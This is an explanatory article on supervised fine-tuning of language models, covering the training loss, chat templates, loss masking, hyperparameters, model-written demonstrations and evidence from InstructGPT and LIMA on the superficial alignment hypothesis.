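# Supervised fine-tuning of language models on expert demonstrations: what it achieves and how it averages its training data

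## Pretrained models and what fine-tuning on demonstrations changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of language model training that starts from a model that has already learned to predict general text. Developers collect prompts, each with a response written by a person or another model, and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. Although SFT takes much less time and money than the earlier training, it turns a model that continues whatever text it receives into one that answers questions and carries out instructions.

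### Continuing a text and answering a question

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Its vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce, usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. Each pick is from a finite list, but the possibilities multiply quickly: Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of just 20 tokens. No model could store a probability for each of them. The probability of a whole response is instead a product of next-token probabilities:

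$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y_t is the t-th token of the response, and y_{<t} denotes the tokens before y_t. The model's parameters, θ, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Pretraining gives the parameters their first useful values. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position they adjust the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting base model's probabilities reflect what tends to follow what in that text. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a high probability therefore means a passage is typical, not necessarily correct.

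That is why a base model can respond oddly to a plain question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, gives the example "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. A web page containing the first question may well be a quiz, so more questions are a reasonable prediction. A fine-tuned model would write "The capital of France is Paris."

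Lambert also prompted a real model, Meta's large base model Llama 3.1 405B Base, with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped. This difference can't be attributed entirely to SFT, because Tülu 3 had also gone through later kinds of training.

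The base model already had the right name but had not been trained to stop there. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trace the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its base model GPT-3. In the accompanying announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI wrote that users could already get GPT-3 to do many tasks with carefully worded prompts, and that the new training could be seen as a way to "unlock" those abilities. OpenAI's argument was that the whole procedure, SFT and everything after it, used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which leaves little room for teaching new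 skills. The argument is plausible, though a training budget is only indirect evidence of what a model has learned.

SFT is usually the second of several training stages. In the InstructGPT recipe, pretraining came first, and then labelers hired by OpenAI wrote responses for SFT. Next, they ranked several of the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusted the SFT model so that its own sampled responses scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original SFT model. Developers have since added RL on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and they now repeat and interleave the stages. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through an initial round of SFT, a long RL run, a second round of SFT on filtered outputs and a final round of RL.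 In several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train a group of specialist models after a shared SFT stage and then combine their skills in a single model.

### The same loss on different text

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the model is trained to reproduce, and the demonstrator is the person or model that wrote the response. SFT uses the same network design, parameter update method and loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) as pretraining, but it trains on demonstrations instead of general text. Because an answer follows every question in this new training text, an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a question.

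The loss in both stages is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the tokens it should reproduce. For N demonstrations with M response tokens in total,

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

With natural logarithms, a demonstrated token that the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum. At probability 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. So the loss falls fastest when the model raises the probability of demonstrated tokens it had given very low probability, regardless of the response's quality.

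Researchers often call the model a policy, a word from RL, when they want to treat it as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. To say how far one policy lies from another, or from the demonstrators, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It equals zero when P and Q are identical and is positive otherwise. Suppose half the demonstrators answer a question with "Yes" and half with "No", while the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1. With the demonstrators as P and the model as Q, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With the roles exchanged it is about 0.37, so the measure isn't symmetric. If the model's probability for "No" approaches zero, the first figure grows without limit, while the second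 never exceeds about 0.69.

Cross-entropy training lowers the first of these two quantities, the divergence from the data to the model. In the example, the cross-entropy is about 1.20, which is the sum of this divergence (0.51) and the entropy of the demonstrators' answers (0.69), a measure of how much those answers vary. Changing the model doesn't affect the entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy is the same as lowering the divergence, as Aboulalaâ shows in general form. Where demonstrators disagree, even a perfect imitator therefore has a loss above zero, and in the example the loss is lowest when the model says "Yes" exactly half the time. The loss increases greatly if a model gives almost no probability to something that demonstrators do, but comparatively little if it puts some probability on things that none of them did. Moving a tenth of its probability to responses that nobody wrote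 adds only about 0.11.

Unlike in the yes-or-no case, the same prompt seldom appears twice in real data. But a network represents similar texts in similar ways, so training on one prompt also changes the probabilities it assigns to answers for similar prompts. The model therefore matches the answers that demonstrators gave across a group of similar prompts.

What a user sees also depends on how the sampling program picks tokens. The main setting is the temperature T. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

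$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u} p(u)^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would have about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (2023) derives this formula as the solution to a trade-off. Below T = 1, the trade-off is between staying close to the model's distribution, measured by KL divergence, and keeping the entropy of the output low. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Greedy decoding picks that token at every step. Temperature doesn't change the model's parameters, so the same SFT model can look varied at one setting and monotonous at another.

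### Imitation before language models

SFT is a form of imitation learning, which is older than language models and developed largely in robotics, where it was useful because an expert can often show a machine a task without being able to write a program for it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field by what the learner takes from the expert. In this division, SFT is behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, rather than inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the goal behind them. One of the first successes of behavioural cloning was ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon project in which a small neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to drive a vehicle from input images.

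Behavioural cloning maximises the log probability of the expert's action given the current state. This is exactly the SFT loss when the state is the prompt plus the response so far and the action is the next token. The expert doesn't have to be human. *LM-GRASP* (2026) uses the same loss to train language models to put jobs in order, with a local search program as the demonstrator.

In early flight-simulator experiments described in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times while the simulator logged their control actions, about 90,000 events in all. A program that learns decision trees turned the logs into rules for an autopilot, which flew very smoothly. Human pilots overcorrect and lose attention, and pruning the trees appears to have removed much of that inconsistency. Bain and Sammut call this a "clean-up effect".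 But the autopilot had no representation of what the pilot was trying to achieve, and it could fail entirely in situations outside the range of the logs.

The experimenters also built a separate autopilot for each pilot, because one might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators. Osa and colleagues note that many imitation methods likewise assume a single expert. Language-model developers instead combine demonstrations from many people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and trained one model on the demonstrations they wrote, with whatever differences of style, knowledge and judgement those contained.

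### The average data labeler

This kind of training only teaches a model to match its demonstrators. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL after pretraining, argues that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as that demonstrator. By this account, it can learn anything that someone can demonstrate, but nothing that people can only judge. The flight simulator result weakens this claim somewhat, since removing a pilot's random errors produced steadier flying than the pilot's own. But steadiness is only one part of flying well, and the improvement came from a pruning step that has no direct counterpart in SFT.

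The best-known popular version of the claim comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and former head of AI at Tesla. In a November 2024 post, which Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Karpathy objected to the mystique of "asking an AI". He wrote that the models basically learn by imitating data from human labelers, and that a user is really consulting "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". When someone suggested asking an AI how to run the government, Karpathy replied that one might as well ask "Mary from Ohio", with $10, thirty minutes for research and a hundred pages of the company's labeling instructions to follow.

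He added qualifications that people often omit when they repeat the line. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, he said that companies hire physicians to answer medical questions and mathematicians to answer mathematical ones, so the labeler may be an expert. The model also keeps what it learned in pretraining, and when no labeler has covered a question, it produces text statistically similar to what labelers wrote for other questions. It may then sound like a physician without having a physician's knowledge or reasoning.

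Even with these additions, the word "average" is ambiguous. Suppose six labelers out of ten would answer a question one way and four the other way. The average labeler could be someone who always gives the majority answer, gives each answer in a ratio of six to four, or writes a compromise that none of the ten would have written. Cross-entropy training pushes the model toward the second, a mixture of the demonstrators' probabilities, and greedy decoding can turn that mixture into the first. If the majority is usually right, a model that always gives the majority answer will be right more often than a typical labeler.

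Karpathy's remark about the average labeler applies most directly to the SFT model, before any RL. The assistants of 2024 had also gone through RL on human comparisons, which averages what labelers prefer rather than what they write. OpenAI had warned in 2022 that even the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group whose preferences should count for more. A year after his remark, in a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) excerpted, Karpathy described RL on automatically checkable tasks as the new major stage of training. In that stage a program computes the score, and there may be no labeler's answer to imitate.

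## How demonstrations are written and how the training runs

Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI hired roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to write InstructGPT's demonstrations. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its own researchers. They also wrote responses to some delicate prompts, and the researchers graded each response from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI used soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement and a grade of 6. InstructGPT's "average labeler" was therefore an average over people who already tended to agree with OpenAI's researchers. The labelers still differed among themselves, and two of them ranking the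 same outputs agreed about 73% of the time.

People seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had labelers write the first prompts, which were of three kinds. For a plain prompt, the labeler made up any task, aiming for variety. For a few-shot prompt, the labeler wrote an instruction and several query–response pairs, such as a request to judge the sentiment of tweets, followed by tweets marked positive or negative. For a user-based prompt, the labeler wrote a task to fit a use that customers had mentioned when they applied for access to OpenAI's programming interface (API). In early 2021, OpenAI released a first model trained on this material. Customers then supplied prompts too, through the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on their data. OpenAI removed personal information and near-duplicates, and took at most about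 200 prompts from any one customer.

The training set had 12,725 prompts, 11,295 from labelers and 1,430 from customers. These were less varied than 12,725 separately written prompts would be, because OpenAI turned each few-shot instruction with K pairs into K training examples, each with one pair as the question and answer and the other K − 1 as context. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens on labelers' prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. Including the examples OpenAI held back for validation, the demonstrations total about 620,000 tokens, the length of a few long novels.

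Labelers followed written instructions that OpenAI revised during the project, and they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They had to infer what the user wanted, skip prompts whose task was very unclear, and consider truthfulness and possible harm. When these aims conflicted, labelers producing training data put helpfulness first. The instructions excerpted in the paper rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, but they were written for the final evaluations, not for the demonstrations. Their advice on being helpful (write clearly, answer the question the user meant to ask, don't ramble) is probably closer to what the demonstrators were told.

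Meta collected about twice as many demonstrations for Llama 2. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that the project started with public instruction datasets but found much of that material too uniform and too poor in quality for training a chat model. Meta set aside millions of these examples and paid vendors for new ones, in which an annotator wrote both the prompt and the response. One sample prompt asks for a poem to help memorize the first ten chemical elements, and the response is a rhyming poem that covers hydrogen through neon. Results "notably improved", and Meta stopped at 27,540 annotations. The paper gives no figures for the improvement, and the new data differed from the old in fit as well as quality, because Meta had commissioned it for dialogue. Data from different vendors also led to markedly different model performance.

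Meta's researchers then compared 180 human-written responses with samples from the SFT model trained on such data. To their surprise, the model's responses were often as good. They concluded that annotators' time would be better spent comparing outputs than writing them.

### From a conversation to a sequence of tokens

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, so the text itself has to show who is speaking. Before training, a program writes each demonstration in a fixed format called the chat template, which puts a marker and a role name, such as "system", "user" or "assistant", before each message and another marker after it. The markers are usually special tokens reserved in the vocabulary for this purpose. The marker that closes the response matters most, because the model is trained to produce it along with the words. When the finished model generates that marker, the software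 around it stops generation and returns control to the user. A base model has not had this training, which is one reason it keeps writing after it has answered.

Models learn this format very literally. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a test of the effect that the Allen Institute for AI ran while preparing its open Olmo 3 models. The developers added instruction data to a late phase of pretraining, with and without the special markers. The model scored 49.43 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without the markers and 0 with them. When the developers kept the template but spelled the markers out in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model could still do arithmetic, but it had begun to emit the markers in its answers, and most of the drop came from a scoring program that could no longer find the answer. The institute decided to keep the markers out of the base model and introduce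 them during SFT.

The network predicts a token at every position, including those in the user's message, but the aim is to train it to answer prompts rather than write them. Touvron and colleagues use a loss mask that sets the loss on prompt tokens to zero, so only the answer tokens contribute to the loss. The model still reads the prompt, which affects every prediction in the answer.

The mask has to cover more text when the model is an AI agent that calls outside tools. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete open recipe that Amazon researchers applied to a public base model. They masked system messages, user messages and tool outputs, since a model shouldn't learn to invent the output of a search engine. They also removed the reasoning from earlier turns of a dialogue. Of the 44.5 billion tokens in their data, 27.0 billion (60.8%) counted toward the loss.

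Finally, the program packs examples together. Hardware works fastest on sequences of equal length, but demonstrations vary from a few words to many pages. Padding the short ones with blank tokens would waste most of the computation, so Touvron and colleagues joined prompts and answers end to end until they filled sequences of 4,096 tokens. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) packed 200,000 conversations into 31,402 sequences of 8,192 tokens, an average of just over six per sequence. Training software can also prevent the model from using one packed example as context for another.

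### The loss on one response

When the prompt is masked, the cross-entropy loss is an average over only the response tokens. For example, if the prompt is "Suggest a name for my cat" and a labeler responded "Try Luna", the loss is an average over three tokens, which are "Try", "Luna" and the marker that ends the response.

| Token to reproduce | Model's probability | Loss (negative natural log) |
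|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Luna | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| closing marker | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 2.53 |
| Mean | | 0.84 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.08, the model's probability for the whole response, and the negative logarithm of 0.08 is again 2.53. The model predicts each token from the labeler's preceding words, not its own. It would have opened with something other than "Try" half the time, but it predicts the second token as if it had written "Try". Because the labeler's words are known in advance, the hardware can compute all three predictions in parallel.

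The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each number in the model should change. If z_v is the model's score for token v, the probabilities are

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If y is the demonstrated token, its loss is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating with respect to any one score gives

$$\frac{\partial (-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

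where the last term is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other. So the gradient at each position is the predicted distribution minus the demonstrated token.

Suppose that at the second position the model gave "Luna" a probability of 0.2, "Milo" 0.5 and all other tokens a total of 0.3. The gradient is then 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for "Luna", +0.5 for "Milo" and +0.3 in total for the rest, which sums to zero. Training moves against the gradient, so the score for "Luna" rises and the others fall, with "Milo" falling the most because it had the highest probability. "Milo" is a perfectly good name for a cat and loses probability only because this labeler didn't write it. A demonstration in which another labeler chose "Milo" would raise its score and lower the score for "Luna". For the first token, where the model already gave "Try" a probability of 0.5, the gradient for the demonstrated token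 is −0.5, and for the closing marker it is only −0.2.

The scores aren't parameters that training can set directly. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how each of the billions of parameters influenced them, averages the result over a batch of examples, and gives the gradient of the loss L with respect to the parameters θ. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

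where η is the learning rate, the size of the step. Real runs use optimizers such as Adam, which also rescale the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients.

When every response token has equal weight, the averaging makes the model resemble demonstrators who write longer responses more closely. A demonstration of 10,000 tokens has a thousand times the weight of one with ten. In the Rufus-Air data, mathematics and coding-agent examples made up 18.8% of the demonstrations but 49.1% of the tokens that counted in training. Examples of general tool use made up 39.6% of the demonstrations but 14.2% of those tokens.

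### Settings, and the choice of when to stop

Touvron and colleagues trained with a learning rate that started at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and declined along a cosine curve, in batches of 64 sequences. They made two complete passes (epochs) through the data. In pretraining, the learning rate had peaked at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest Llama 2 models and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the smaller ones, about 7 to 15 times as high. A low learning rate and a short run help preserve what the base model learned in pretraining. Later developers have stayed in the same range. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an SFT peak of exactly a tenth of the pretraining peak, and the Allen Institute's *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The amount of data per update has grown far more than the learning rate.

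| Model | Source | Training data | Peak learning rate | Batch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | Ouyang and colleagues | 12,725 prompts | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 examples | 16 |
| Llama 2 | Touvron and colleagues | 27,540 annotations | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens | 2 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B, reasoning version | *Olmo Hybrid* | 2.9 million examples | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 million tokens | 2 |
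| Mellum2, reasoning version | *Mellum2 Technical Report* | about 167 billion tokens over the run | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 sequences of 131,072 tokens | 3 |
| Rufus-Air | Chang and colleagues | 9.0 million examples | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,096 sequences | 3 |

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models for sixteen epochs, even though the validation loss, measured on demonstrations held out of training, was lowest after one. Developers usually stop training when this loss starts to rise, because the rise means that the model has begun to memorize its examples. But with further training, human raters liked the outputs better, and the reward-model scores also improved. OpenAI therefore chose the final SFT models by reward-model score, which it found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

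A likely explanation is that the validation loss measures the probability that the model gives to one person's exact wording. Suppose that after many epochs the model gives "Milo" 0.97 and "Luna" 0.01. The loss on a validation example in which the labeler wrote "Luna" is now 4.6, up from 1.6. A user who asks for a name gets "Milo" almost every time. The loss has risen because the model became overconfident about a choice among good answers, and a user who sees only one response can't notice that. Overconfidence does matter to someone who wants many different suggestions or who reads the probabilities as a measure of certainty. A low loss means that the model predicts the demonstrators' text well, but the quality of its own writing has to be tested separately.

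InstructGPT's SFT models were trained on labelers' demonstrations, but they also depended on labelers' rankings, because OpenAI used a reward model trained on those rankings to choose which checkpoint to keep. OpenAI started RL from separate models, which it trained for two epochs rather than sixteen, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. The RL penalty measured distance from these models.

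The training loss in the Rufus-Air run was misleading in a different way, because it kept falling after scores on mathematics, science and instruction-following tests had stopped rising during the first epoch. It fell from 0.84 per token to 0.42 by the end of the first epoch and 0.34 by the end of the third, which means the geometric mean probability of a demonstrated token rose from about 0.43 to 0.71. The later reductions in loss came from seeing the same examples again, so Chang and colleagues continued with a checkpoint from step 3,799 of 7,112. The Allen Institute also chose among its Olmo 3 checkpoints by test scores, along with a set of questions that staff judged informally. Its final reasoning SFT model was a weighted merge of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

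### Demonstrations written by models

In the open recipes of 2025 and 2026, other models wrote nearly all the responses. The Allen Institute assembled about 2.27 million examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. People wrote many of the prompts, including some 83,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but the responses came largely from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Chang and colleagues took all nine million Rufus-Air examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no human annotation. Several of those datasets contain the output of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or OpenAI's open-weight models. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the SFT data for that model came mainly from Nvidia's Nemotron collections, with synthetic additions.

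Much of the growth in volume comes from reasoning traces, the long working-out that a model writes before its answer. Few people would write thousands of words of trial and error for every problem, but a reasoning model does so by default. *Jais 3* (2026) describes SFT of an Arabic-centered model on 22.2 million examples totaling 40.8 billion tokens. The developers drew these examples from a larger pool in which reasoning traces make up about half of the response tokens. The examples for Olmo Hybrid's reasoning version are much longer than those for its ordinary version, with 2.9 million examples totaling 47.6 billion tokens compared with 2.2 million totaling 3.4 billion.

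Responses now take little effort to write, so the skilled work has shifted to selecting them. For programming problems, the Allen Institute sampled up to 16 responses per prompt from QwQ-32B and kept those that passed test cases written by GPT-4.1. It also removed responses with incomplete reasoning or heavy repetition, and those that mentioned another developer, which might have taught Olmo to say that developer made it. When no program can check the answer, a model often judges it. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's team sampled several candidates for each request from its strongest internal models. A separate model then compared every pair for accuracy, usefulness and style. For code, an agent acting as a user tried the solutions, and the team discarded those that didn't work.

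Filtering changes what the SFT model imitates. If a demonstrator writes response y with probability q(y | x), and a filter accepts the responses in a set A, the training data follow

$$q_A(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in A} q(y' \mid x)} \quad \text{for } y \in A$$

and zero for everything else. Take a demonstrator that solves a problem in 30% of attempts. Sixteen attempts yield about five correct solutions, and the SFT model trains only on those, so it copies a demonstrator that is always right as far as the tests can tell. On a problem that the demonstrator solves 2% of the time, there is only a 28% chance that any of the sixteen attempts succeeds. The filter thus removes wrong answers and hard problems together, and an easy problem contributes more examples than a difficult one unless developers cap the number.

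*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes training two specialist versions of a model, one for agent tasks and one for conversation and safety, and later combining them. Reflection generated many of the demonstrations for both with earlier checkpoints of its own model. For tool-use tasks, it kept at most three attempts per task, and only those that earned full marks. A judging model then checked whether each attempt followed instructions, whether the facts it reported came from the tools' output, and whether its reasoning fitted its actions. Some public examples contained no reasoning, so Reflection added it afterwards and graded it for consistency. On those examples, the model learns to reproduce reasoning that was not used to reach the answer.

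Developers also use a model's failures to decide which demonstrations to produce. For *Motif 3*, they trained a preliminary SFT model and used it to find the decisions where failed agent runs tended to go wrong. They generated similar situations, obtained corrected actions for them, and added these to the data. Then they discarded the preliminary model and trained the final one from the pretrained checkpoint.

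Developers choose the mixture by experiment. The Allen Institute trained small test models on a base set of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 from one additional source at a time. Adding prompts with precise formatting constraints raised the score on IFEval, a test of following such constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4, while a programming score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. Every source helped on at least one test, so the final mixture contains some of each. Developers must also remove examples that overlap with the tests, or the scores would partly measure memory. Chang and colleagues deleted 4,187 of nine million examples for this reason and acknowledge that rewritten test questions could still remain.

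These recipes still use human writing in a few places. Reflection trained its conversational specialist partly on handwritten examples of the model describing who it is, because text from other models would be wrong on this subject. Together with synthetic examples of the same kind, these made up 0.48% of the demonstrations and 0.01% of the tokens. For questions about long documents, vendors supplied tasks with rubrics in which human experts listed what a good answer must contain. An open-weight model wrote the candidate answers, and a judging model scored them against the rubric.

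Reflection is only one developer, and its choices may not be typical. Chang and colleagues complain that most reports on this stage of training leave out details another team would need to repeat it, and companies that sell closed models have commercial reasons to disclose even less. Those companies may well still employ the physicians and mathematicians whom Karpathy mentioned in 2024 to write responses. For open models, the role of Karpathy's "average data labeler" now belongs mostly to another language model, which generates many responses that a third model then filters.

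## What fine-tuning on demonstrations achieves

To evaluate InstructGPT, OpenAI measured how often labelers preferred each model's output to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, using prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. GPT-3 did worst, but it improved with a few-shot prefix, a block of worked examples placed before the user's request. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and OpenAI used the one with the highest reward-model score. The SFT model did better than GPT-3 with this prefix, and the RL model did best.

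The paper's best-known figures are for models after RL. At full size, the RL model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and prompted GPT-3 in 71%. Even an RL model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the full-sized RL model also beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time, so much of the improvement came after SFT. The RL model apparently beat the SFT model slightly more often than it beat prompted GPT-3, the weaker opponent, but the margins of error on those two results are 2 and 4 points, and pairwise preferences don't have to be consistent.

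OpenAI got better evidence of what the demonstrations themselves contributed by also fine-tuning GPT-3 on T0 and FLAN, two collections of public language tasks (classification, question answering, summarization and so on) rewritten as instructions. Both models were trained by SFT from the same base model as the InstructGPT SFT model, but on about a million examples each, roughly 80 times as many. The T0 model won only 26.8% of comparisons with the InstructGPT SFT model, and the FLAN model won 29.8%. Both scored about the same as prompted GPT-3 on a seven-point quality scale, which suggests that SFT on the labelers' demonstrations had a similar lead over a good prompt.

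Ouyang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets tend to focus on tasks that a program can grade. The comparison also favored the SFT model because its training prompts and the test prompts came partly from the same source, and the judges belonged to the group that wrote its demonstrations. To check whether the choice of judges affected the results, OpenAI used a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data. These labelers preferred the InstructGPT models to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original judges.

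SFT also took very little computation, 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), compared with 60 for RL and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. However, the SFT model did poorly on one test, in which labelers rated continuations of web text chosen to provoke offensive language. It was the least toxic of three models but also the least preferred. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its continuations were very short or degenerate.

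Most surprisingly, InstructGPT followed kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data. More than 96% of the data was English, yet when asked in French for a story about a frog traveling to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one. GPT-3 responded to the same request with more story prompts. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3. But OpenAI hand-picked these prompts and didn't measure the effect, and InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. The examples also come from the model after RL, so it's unclear from them how much of this ability was already present after SFT.

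### The superficial alignment hypothesis

One explanation for the carry-over is that GPT-3 could already write stories in French, and training only had to teach it to fulfill requests. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of good demonstrations should be enough for the later training.

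LIMA, a paper by researchers mostly at Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without RL. Of these, 400 were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 came from a public task collection. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The dataset had less than a tenth as many examples as the one used for InstructGPT's SFT model, but at about 750,000 tokens, it had at least as much text. The wikiHow articles supplied about half of the response text.

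Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA also did better than a model trained from the same base on 52,000 mostly machine-generated examples.

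In experiments with a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that training on up to sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data did not make responses more helpful, as graded by ChatGPT. Removing their quality filters lowered the score by half a point on a six-point scale. Training on wikiHow data, where every prompt is a "how to" question, worked less well than training on the more varied Stack Exchange questions.

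The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a smaller test of conversation. LIMA's model was trained on 1,000 examples, each with one question and one answer, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. When the researchers added 30 multi-turn dialogues and trained again from the base model, the new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are probably too few to teach a model how conversation works, so they more likely showed it that conversation was wanted. However, the test covered only ten conversations.

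All of this evidence depends on people or chat models judging chat answers, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tasks with definite answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%, so an evaluation like LIMA's would have picked the less accurate model.

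Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of data, and found that scores rose roughly as a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each case. If b were 4, for instance, doubling the data would multiply the score by about 1.19. (The law can't hold indefinitely, since no score exceeds 100%.) They had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 problems.

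This is evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough for any task, but weaker evidence that SFT taught new reasoning. A model that can already solve a problem on some attempts will score higher if training makes it do so consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

Part of the difficulty is that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capability" well enough for the two sides to test the same claim. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure based on information. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

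$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights, and these take up most of its length. If a short program turns a base model into a good mathematics solver, the base model must already have contained most of the necessary information. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit.

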